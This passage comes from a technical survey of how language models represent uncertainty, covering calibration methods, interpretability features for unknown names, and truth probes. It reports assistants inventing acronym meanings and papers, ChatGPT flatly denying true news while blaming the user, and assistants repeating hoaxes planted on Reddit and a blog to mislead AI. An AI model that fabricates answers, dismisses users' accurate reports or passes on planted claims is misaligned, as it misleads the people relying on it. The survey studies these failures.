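The expected log loss on such a sequence is also lowest when the model gives the right answer. For the coin of unknown bias, raising the probability of a repeat from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the expected loss on the second toss from 0.69 to 0.64 nats. For the settled question, raising it to 1 lowers the loss to zero. For the fair coin, raising it to 2/3 would increase the expected loss to 0.75 nats. This is compatible with the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, because the model now makes its second prediction after seeing the first outcome.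 Ordinary text contains many such sequences. A biography that mentions its subject's birthday twice will usually give the same date both times, whereas a record of dice rolls will not keep repeating one number.

*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) defines epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which further answers would reduce the expected loss. With the log loss and unlimited further answers, that amount is 0 for the fair coin, 0.19 nats for the coin of unknown bias and 0.69 nats for the settled question. The rest of the original 0.69 nats is aleatoric. In the paper's method, the model generates the further answers itself, so nobody has to collect real ones. This assumes that the model updates on its own answers roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The paper cites experiments on synthetic numerical data in which this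 held only when the number of added answers was small.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues turn the idea into a training method. They give a model each question with two independent answers and use the log loss to train it to predict both, with the first answer visible while it predicts the second. If the model already predicts the distribution of answers correctly, seeing one of them is no help. Otherwise, it can improve its second prediction by drawing on the first answer, which they call cheating. To measure this for an answer $y$, they compare its probability before and after the model sees $y$ as somebody else's answer:

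$$C(y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid \text{the other answer was } y)}$$

For a random date, both probabilities are 1/365, so $C$ is 1. For the stranger's birthday, a model that has just seen the answer "3 May" should assign a probability of 1 to the other answer also being "3 May", so $C$ is 1/365. $C$ therefore differs between the two cases even though their original probabilities were identical.

Johnson and colleagues proved that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the average of $1 - C$ is an upper limit on how often the model gives an answer that the people or process it imitates would never give. For a guessed birthday, that limit is 364/365, which is the chance that the guess is wrong. They also proved that calibration on pairs is equivalent to reporting the correct average and spread of the true probabilities among the cases the model can't tell apart.

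The method was tested on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. In the best pair-trained network, the estimated variance differed from the true squared error by an average of 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the best alternative, a group of eight networks. On a harder version of the task, with more kinds of image and the middle of each picture scrambled, the gap for the best pair-trained network was 0.011. The group of eight gave the same variance estimate as before, 0.014, although its squared error had risen from 0.053 to 0.148. The eight networks had mostly made the same mistakes, so their agreement did not show that they were accurate.

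Another experiment used text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer (19 million parameters) on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each paired with a randomly chosen true reply. A reply could name the digit, spell it or say whether it was even. Early digits came up often in training and late ones rarely. The table shows some of the model's replies about digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned. The last column shows how confident someone should be in each reply if they consider all ten digits equally likely.

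| Reply | Probability of the reply | $C$ | Share of digits that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.2% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.5% | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| "That's the number six" | 1.0% | 0.29 | 0.1 |

The probabilities are low because there are many ways to reply, and they carry almost no information about whether a reply is true. $C$ is close to the right confidence for three of the four replies and about three times too high for the other. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false replies was usually at or slightly below $1 - C$, as the theorem predicts. But the model was not perfectly calibrated on pairs, and a few garbled replies got values of $C$ above 10,000, although $C$ should never exceed 1.

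The method requires two independent answers to the same question during training. These are easy to get when a program writes the replies, and affordable when people label pictures. Answers on the web may not be independent, since two articles may agree about a birthday because one copied the other. If people copy answers on which they would otherwise have differed, the answers match more often than independent ones would, and the method counts real variation in people's answers as ignorance in the model.

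As with ordinary calibration, the standard is what people say, so a model that has learned a myth everyone believes gets a $C$ of 1. Johnson and colleagues are optimistic that the method will work for large language models, and suggest collecting pairs of answers for fine-tuning, but their own language experiment is on a much smaller scale.

### More than two answers

Two answers reveal the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to any number of answers. Its example is a model that gives a 50% probability that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, and doctors would split evenly over it. Or it may be clear to doctors, but the model can't tell the clear X-rays that call for a cast from those that don't.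 Two doctors looking at each X-ray independently would disagree half the time on the ambiguous ones and always agree on the clear ones.

In this approach the model outputs a set of weights over possible probabilities. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same weights, the true probabilities are distributed according to those weights. Ahdritz and colleagues proved that the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average over those cases, whatever process produces the answers. The guarantee applies to the group as a whole, not to each case. If half the X-rays in a group are ambiguous and half are clear, the model outputs that mixture for every one.

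Even if a model trained on $k$ answers per question predicts sets of $k$ answers perfectly, its weights can still have an error of up to $\ell/(2\sqrt{k})$, where $\ell$ is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, this limit is 0.71 with two answers and 0.1 with a hundred. Some measures of uncertainty require fewer answers. With the Brier score, two are enough, because the aleatoric part is half the rate at which independent answers disagree.

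Developers can also add the weights to a finished model by collecting several answers for each group of cases that the model treats alike. For a yes-or-no question, the theorem requires about 1,000 pairs per group to get within 0.1 of the distribution of pairs with 95% confidence. Ahdritz and colleagues report that the method gave useful results on image classification. They acknowledge that it can't be used where an outcome happens only once, as with a patient's health. They suggest that a small model could learn from a larger one, which can answer a question as often as needed. But the small model would then learn how the larger one answers, including its mistakes.

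### A larger model as a stand-in for the knowable

Researchers rarely have more than one continuation of the same passage to compare. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, addressed this problem by using a larger model. A small model may be unsure of the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in". If a much larger model is nearly certain that it is "Sweden", the small model's uncertainty is probably epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance. After "Vänern is", many words would be natural, so both models should be unsure.

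They measured each model's uncertainty by its entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They then trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to predict whether the 65-billion-parameter version would be nearly certain of the next token. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after both models were trained. Large and small models tend to be unsure about the same tokens, so the researchers compared only tokens on which the small model was about equally unsure. They also balanced the examples by the preceding token.

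The probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia and, without further training, above 0.8 on different kinds of text, such as computer code. Since the small model was about equally uncertain on both kinds of token, its activations must contain information about the source of its uncertainty, not only its size. Whether activations also carry information about the truth of a claim is a separate question.

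The method mislabels uncertainty that comes from ignorance shared by both models. If neither model has learned an obscure person's birthday, both models' predictions are uncertain, and the method counts the small model's uncertainty as chance. It can therefore identify facts that only a larger model has learned, but it misclassifies facts missing from both models' training text. The researchers also made the task easier by leaving out tokens on which the large model's predictions were only moderately more certain than the small model's. Ahdritz and colleagues say the probes still miss too many cases of epistemic uncertainty in realistic text to be practical.

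### Repeating an answer in the prompt

A model that has learned from sequences when to expect a repeat should respond differently to a hint depending on the kind of question. Ahdritz and colleagues first tested this with artificial data. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on two types of question. Each question had a code number, an answer of 0 or 1, and a marker showing its type. Questions of one type had a random answer that stayed the same every time they appeared, while the answer to the other type was drawn again each time.

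On new questions, the trained model started at 50% for both types. After seeing an answer in the prompt, it changed its prediction for questions with fixed answers and kept it near 50% for the rest. So a next-token predictor trained with the log loss learned to treat ignorance and chance differently. The marker made this much easier than it would be in ordinary text, which doesn't label questions as settled.

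For real text, the researchers take the small model's most likely next tokens, put each completed sentence before the original prompt as a hint, and have the model predict again. Given the hint "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", a model that doesn't know the answer should become much more confident in "Norway". Given "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", the model should still assign substantial probability to "lakes" and "cities". The score is the lowest entropy that any hint produces. With LLaMA models, this score predicted the larger model's certainty with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for ordinary entropy. The method needs a larger model only to check the results.

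The test failed on Pythia, another family of models, which tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt. The test's main assumption is that a model copies a hint only because it lacks the answer, but models also copy for other reasons. Yadkori and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2024. According to Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), this method relies on the idea that a wrong answer in the prompt is less likely to mislead a model that is sure of the right one. Tomov and colleagues doubt this, because other research has found that models often follow the prompt when it conflicts with what they have learned.

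### Questions with several right answers

The most widely used measure of uncertainty for language models is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023. It is the entropy of the model's answers after grouping them by meaning. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, in three different wordings that occur four times, twice and once, and three say "Sydney". The entropy over the wordings is 1.28 nats, but the semantic entropy is

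$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.61$$

If all ten answers meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, however varied the wording.

Semantic entropy works as a measure of ignorance if the question has one right answer. If a model is asked to name one princess in the film *Frozen*, Elsa and Anna are both right. Tomov and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia that Elsa should get 67% of the answers and Anna 33%. A model that matches these figures has a semantic entropy of 0.63 nats, slightly more than the model that is unsure about Canberra. Wang and Holmes point out that semantic entropy can also be high when a model is certain of an answer but supports it with different facts each time, because few of its replies then mean the same thing.

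Tomov and colleagues proved that no calculation based only on a model's distribution of answers can separate ignorance from chance. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's. For a model that splits its answers evenly between two options, the divergence is zero if the true split is even and 0.69 nats if only one option is right. Any formula that uses only the model's split gives the same value in both cases.

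To measure how much this matters, they adapted two sets of questions with several acceptable answers, MAQA (468 questions) and AmbigQA (2,553). They estimated the right distribution for each question by counting how often each answer is stated in English Wikipedia. They then tested base and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each score is the chance that a method correctly ranks two questions by the model's epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, they also used TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer.

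| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated answers (Yadkori and colleagues) | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probes on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among several models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All four methods did much worse when questions had more than one right answer. That includes the repeated-answer method, which Yadkori and colleagues had designed for such questions.

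Part of the drop may come from what the researchers counted as uncertainty. One question was to name an essential component of the fire triangle, and the shares in the Wikipedia counts were 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. A model that answers "oxygen" 90% of the time gets a high score for epistemic uncertainty, although it may have learned all three components and just tend to name oxygen. Tomov and colleagues found similar counts in two other large collections of text. This makes the counts a more reliable record of what people write, but it doesn't show that a model that departs from them is ignorant. Their proof about single distributions doesn't depend on the counts.

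The probe results also seem to conflict with the scores above 0.9 that Ahdritz and colleagues reported. But those earlier probes had an easier task. They sorted individual tokens into two well-separated classes, whereas the probes in the later study had to rank whole questions by an exact divergence, with only 468 questions to learn from. Tomov and colleagues conclude that activations hold no further information about epistemic uncertainty, but the failure of these particular probes, trained on these questions, is weak evidence for that.

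Testing whether a model knows when to abstain does not show whether it distinguishes ignorance from chance. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tests four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions with factual answers and 100 unanswerable ones, and asks them to answer correctly or abstain. Some of the unanswerable questions are about people who don't exist, and some are about future events. A model could get a perfect score on the unanswerable questions by declining them all, even if it represented a missing fact the same way as an outcome that chance has yet to decide.

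## Can a model tell an unfamiliar claim from an unlikely one?

A low credence can come from knowledge, as with the claim that penguins can fly, or from ignorance, as with a guess about who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award. One news report could settle who won the award, but one report of a flying penguin should mainly make us doubt the reporter. A model that treated both claims only as improbable would be either too slow to believe the first report or too quick to believe the second.

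### Why low probability is a poor test of novelty

The simplest test of novelty would use the probability a model assigns to a text. Training raises the probability of text like the training data, so a low probability might mean that the text is new to the model. Researchers proposed the same test for pictures. They would train a generative model, which assigns a probability density to every possible picture, and distrust a classifier's output on any picture with a low density.

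Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and gave it photographs of house numbers. They also trained one on pictures of clothing and gave it handwritten digits. The table shows how many bits each model needed per number in a picture, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

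| Training pictures | The training pictures themselves | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures of another kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals and vehicles | 3.39 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.90 | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood than the pictures they had trained on. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.07 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model rated a picture of a house number about $2^{3300}$ times as likely as a new photograph of the kind it had trained on. But a model trained on house numbers did not give the pictures of animals and vehicles a higher likelihood.

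Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected a quirk of the formula. Glow converts each picture $x$ into another list of numbers $z = f(x)$, and its log-likelihood has two parts:

$$\ln p(x) = \ln p(z) + \ln\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first part was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be. The second part, which measures how much $f$ stretches the space around a picture, was much higher and outweighed the first. But when the researchers retrained Glow so that the second part was the same for every picture, the house numbers still scored higher overall. The effect also appeared in two other types of model. One of them, PixelCNN, predicts a picture one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts text one token at a time.

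*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is worst when the new data is "simpler" than the training data. A picture of a plain blue wall is easy to predict pixel by pixel, even for a model that has never seen a wall.

The same should be true of text. A page that repeats "the shop is open" 200 times is unlike almost anything people write, but after a few repetitions each word is easy to predict, so the page can get a far higher probability than a newspaper article of the same length. Invented names can also be easy to predict if they follow a pattern. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection research centre HZI, points out that microbe names follow a rigid international format, so a made-up species can look as authentic as a real one.

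### What a test of novelty has to assume

An unusually high likelihood can be a sign that an input is new. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are so many such sequences that 100 tosses nearly always include some tails, so someone who saw 100 heads should suspect that a different coin was used.

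Information theorists call the usual results the typical set. It contains the sequences whose average log loss is close to what the model expects:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $n$ is the length of the sequence, $H$ is the expected log loss per item, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. For the coin, $H$ is 0.325 nats per toss, but 100 heads have an average log loss of 0.105, so they fall outside the set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the pictures of house numbers fell outside the set for the same reason. Their test flags inputs whose likelihood is too high or too low, and it detected the unfamiliar pictures in several of the difficult cases.

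This test also misses some anomalies. A machine that always produced 90 heads followed by 10 tails would pass every time, because the log loss of that sequence is exactly typical. The pattern would be found only if someone thought to check the order of the results.

Bayes' rule shows why some such choice is unavoidable. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs comes from a new source, then after observing an input $x$,

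$$\frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{P(\text{old} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Training gives the model an estimate of $p_{\text{old}}$ but not of $p_{\text{new}}$, since nobody has collected the new inputs yet. Flagging everything with a low $p_{\text{old}}$ amounts to assuming that $p_{\text{new}}$ is the same for every $x$, so that new pictures are spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels. Nearly all of those arrangements look like television static, so the assumption works well for detecting static but badly for detecting house numbers.

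The meaning of "evenly" also depends on how one describes the data. If squares with sides of up to 10 cm are spread evenly by side length, half of them have sides under 5 cm, but if they are spread evenly by area, only a quarter do.

Whether a claim is unfamiliar depends on which differences from earlier text count. Most long sentences have new wording, including ones that restate something everybody knows. A claim can also be new because it mentions an unknown name, links two well-known names in a way nobody has written about, or reports something that happened last night. A model could detect one kind of novelty and miss the others.

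### Features that mark known and unknown names

The best evidence that models detect novelty concerns names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given token. Each position in the list is called a feature, and researchers can often work out what kind of text activates it.

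The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. They scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active on known and unknown names, so a feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four categories and chose the top ones, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low.

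The resulting "unknown" feature is active on the invented player Wilson Brown and on two slightly altered titles, "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It therefore responds to more than rare words. The "known" feature is active on the real titles.

Whether a model can recall facts about a name is only a rough guide to whether the name was in its training text. A closer test used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown features were active more often on these titles and the known features less often, although Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in earlier text.

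The researchers then changed the features while the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names. When they increased the unknown feature, the model declined almost every question. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, the model declined far fewer. Increasing the known feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9B model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

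The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so training to predict text had already produced a signal of whether a name was known. Post-training seems to have connected this signal to refusals. The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. When the researchers increased the feature for unknown names, the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name paid less attention to it.

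One should be careful about concluding that the feature controls the model's level of doubt, because the changes were very large, around twice the overall size of the activations. When asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered "Berlin, Germany". At moderate settings it replied that it had no access to such details, but at a higher setting it described him as a professional soccer player.

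In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model, traced how features in the copy influenced one another, and then tested the results by changing features in the real model. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

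In Lindsey and colleagues' account, the model refuses by default. Features that are active in any chat switch on a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and known answers suppress the whole group, and it answers "Basketball". When the researchers increased the known-answer features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they reduced those features for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words like "Underspecified".

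Increasing the unknown-name features unexpectedly did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and interventions had to be strong to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from these successes.

The "can't answer" features are active both when the assistant lacks information and when it questions or corrects the premise of a question. This matters for telling unfamiliar claims from unlikely ones, because the replies "I don't know whether that happened" and "that didn't happen" appear to involve some of the same features in this model.

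The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a small experiment with the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Michael Jordan. Even without any refusal training, it gave no answer a high probability for the unknown name, Michael Batkin, and its top answer was "golf" at 12.1%. Boosting features specific to Jordan on Batkin's name raised "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%.

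All of this concerns the novelty of a name, and a claim is more than a name. A model that registered only whether it recognised the name would treat these two sentences about Batkin alike, and these two about Jordan alike:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown name | Michael Batkin plays golf. | Michael Batkin plays golf on the Moon every week. |
| Known name | Michael Jordan has played golf. | Michael Jordan is a Portuguese goalkeeper. |

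Comparing the sentences within each row would show whether a model also represents improbability. The experiments on names did not include such a comparison.

### A familiar name with an unfamiliar fact

Recognising a name can lead a model to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

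The researchers found that several of the features for known names and known answers were active for Karpathy, more weakly than for Michael Jordan but apparently strongly enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model declined to answer. The model seems to have answered because Karpathy was familiar, although it couldn't recall any paper of his.

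*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a model's internal states reflect patterns of recalling knowledge, not truthfulness. On that view, a falsehood that draws on well-learned associations would produce internal states much like those of a real memory. The Karpathy answer fits, since he and the paper in that answer are both closely associated with deep learning.

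There is some evidence of a signal about the question itself. In another small Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that the model went on to answer. They found a feature whose activity just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which leaves many errors undetected. On ordinary text, the feature is active in phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed", so it may be a general marker of missing information.

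A model can also represent that a question has no answer and answer it anyway. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question is answerable separately from whether it is about to decline to answer. If so, a made-up answer is weak evidence that a model did not detect anything unusual.

### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

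What a model outputs for an unfamiliar question depends heavily on the examples that developers used after pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a simple explanation. If the model has learned nothing useful about a group of training questions, it can't learn to match each one to its answer in a way that carries over to new questions. It can still lower its loss by learning the best single response to the whole group:

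$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

$s_i$ is the target answer or reward for question $i$, and $P$ is a distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess". With the log loss, $P$ is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples.

Researchers trained several versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions. For one version, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For another, half were B and half were C. On new questions, both models usually gave the right letter the highest probability when the subject was familiar. As questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

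The researchers did the same with trivia questions. A model trained on the right answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, but the researchers assigned them without regard to familiarity, and how often it abstained did not depend on how familiar a question was. The second model's network must therefore have carried some information about how unfamiliar a new question was.

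Rewards can also set a model's default response to unfamiliar questions. If a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, a random guess among four options averages −1.75 points. Kang and colleagues found that the model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so lost none.

However, their measure of familiarity for the exam questions was the base model's log loss on the right answer, which measures failure rather than novelty. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four letters would give each 25%, a loss of 1.39 nats. Any higher loss means that the model gave a wrong answer more probability than the right one, perhaps because it had learned a common myth. The "most unfamiliar" questions therefore probably included some for which the model gave a wrong answer high probability.

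The most informative experiment on doubt about claims used reward models, which judge other models' answers. Each model was given questions with proposed answers and trained to predict whether the answers were correct. If all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, and if they were all incorrect, it learned to rate such answers as incorrect. A model's training examples can therefore lead it to either accept or reject unfamiliar claims.

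Either habit can be reasonable. If 30% of the unfamiliar claims in the training examples are true, the log loss rewards a default credence of 30%. That default is sensible as long as a similar share of the unfamiliar claims that users ask about are true, but it will be too high or too low if the share is different.

Commercial assistants still sometimes invent answers. On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said trades on the New York Stock Exchange, though the name doesn't match the letters. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

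All three answers were wrong, and only ChatGPT's included a hint of doubt, noting that the letters can stand for different things in different contexts. We can't tell from the replies whether the models represented the acronym as unfamiliar. If an acronym doesn't activate the features for unfamiliar names, the refusal mechanism may have been activated less strongly, but nobody has traced how the models produced these answers.

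A model with no answer to recall is likely to invent a different one each time, so asking twice can expose invented answers. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each factual question in SimpleQA twice, then abstain if they judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. Many of its wrong answers were therefore unstable, which suggests ignorance rather than a firm false belief.

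### True news that assistants reject

At the start of 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Brian Barrett, an editor at *Wired*, asked four assistants about it. Claude and Google's assistant answered correctly. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity also blamed misinformation, and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

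Major news organisations had already reported the capture. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, argues that a model on its own has no information about events after its training ended. That explains why the model had no information about the capture, but not why it denied it, since a model with the same training data could have replied that its information ended before the date in question.

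Having met no report of an event can be a good reason to doubt it. It depends on whether the training text would have mentioned the event if it had happened. Suppose for simplicity that nobody writes about an event that didn't happen. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times P(\text{silence} \mid \text{true})$$

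The table applies this to three claims that would each deserve a credence of 10% before one considered the silence.

| Claim | Chance of a mention if true | Credence given the silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A major public event before the training data ended | 99% | 0.1% |
| An obscure event before the training data ended | 1% | 9.9% |
| Any event after the training data ended | 0% | 10% |

ChatGPT and Perplexity treated the capture as improbable (the first row) when they should have treated it as too new to judge (the last row). Perplexity made this mistake even though its reply included the date that should have prevented it. Models might confuse the two cases if they correct false premises and admit ignorance through shared mechanisms, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, but there is no direct evidence that this was the cause.

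Being asked about an event is also evidence that it happened. Suppose a model gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that a president has been captured in the months since its training ended. If people are 1,000 times more likely to ask about a capture that has happened than one that hasn't, the question alone raises the probability to about 50%. The model should then look it up or say that it can't tell.

Marcus reports that the problem apparently disappeared within a couple of hours, and he suspects that OpenAI patched it by hand. Two of the four assistants answered correctly from the start, so a system built around a language model doesn't have to make this mistake. But one editor's questions about one event can't show how common the mistake is.

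### Invented news that assistants accept

Assistants also make the opposite mistake. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's assistant falsely told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies (Tom's Guide, *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*). It also said that Vice President JD Vance had caught the disease and died slightly earlier. According to Minfin's *Дональд Трамп умер от бешенства — и это дело рук 45 тысяч Reddit-пользователей* (2026), the story seems to have come from a Reddit forum whose 45,000 subscribers post absurd fiction to mislead AI systems.

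This claim was new and very improbable, and the assistant's answer reflected neither. That doesn't prove that the underlying model had a high credence in the claim. If the system searched the web and put the posts in the prompt, the model may only have summarised them, as it would summarise a novel. Testing the model's own credence would require asking it the same question without the search results.

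A more deliberate test used a claim that was new but not especially implausible. In February 2026, a technology reporter published a blog post claiming that he was the world's best hot-dog-eating tech journalist, based on an event that never took place. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that leading assistants, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, repeated the claim within 24 hours. They had no earlier evidence against it, so a very low credence would have been hard to justify. But the reporter was the only source, and a careful answer would have mentioned that.

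The Maduro and hot-dog cases need opposite corrections. An assistant that became more sceptical of new claims would reject more real news along with more hoaxes, and a more trusting one would accept more of both. To do better on both cases, the assistant needs information about the source, such as whether several independent news organisations report the event or only someone with a stake in it does.

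Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple chatbots repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity had written about the claims. A good answer treats a claim as unverified before a fact-check exists and as probably false afterward, because there is then published evidence against it.

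## Do a model's hidden states carry a signal of truth?

A chatbot's reply to a doubtful claim depends on its post-training and on any web pages in its prompt, so the reply may not match what the model represents about the claim. Researchers therefore train probes on the model's activations, and several have found patterns that separate true sentences from false ones. It is harder to show that these patterns represent truth rather than something that usually accompanies it, or that they measure how likely a claim is to be true.

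### From labelled sentences to a direction

To train a probe, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false and run each one through the model. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per sentence. The probe receives these numbers and the label "true" or "false", but not the sentence.

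The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ is its average over the training sentences, and $w$ is the list of weights. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the higher the probe's output.

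Suppose each list had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference between these averages, (2, −1), can serve as $w$. With equal numbers of true and false sentences, $\mu$ is (2, 1.5). A new sentence with activations of (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, and the probe outputs 0.82.

A probe learns whatever pattern predicts the labels, and that pattern may not be truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier trained on pictures that show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise the background, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

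A probe that seems to detect whether sentences are true could instead be detecting how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between truth and log-probability in Llama 2 70B. It was 0.85 for simple statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for statements about what Spanish words mean, so a probe that detected only probable text would do very well on both sets. Adding "not" to the statements reversed the correlations, to −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is still a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in".

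### Probes that work on new topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in an entry from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained each probe, a small neural network, on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth.

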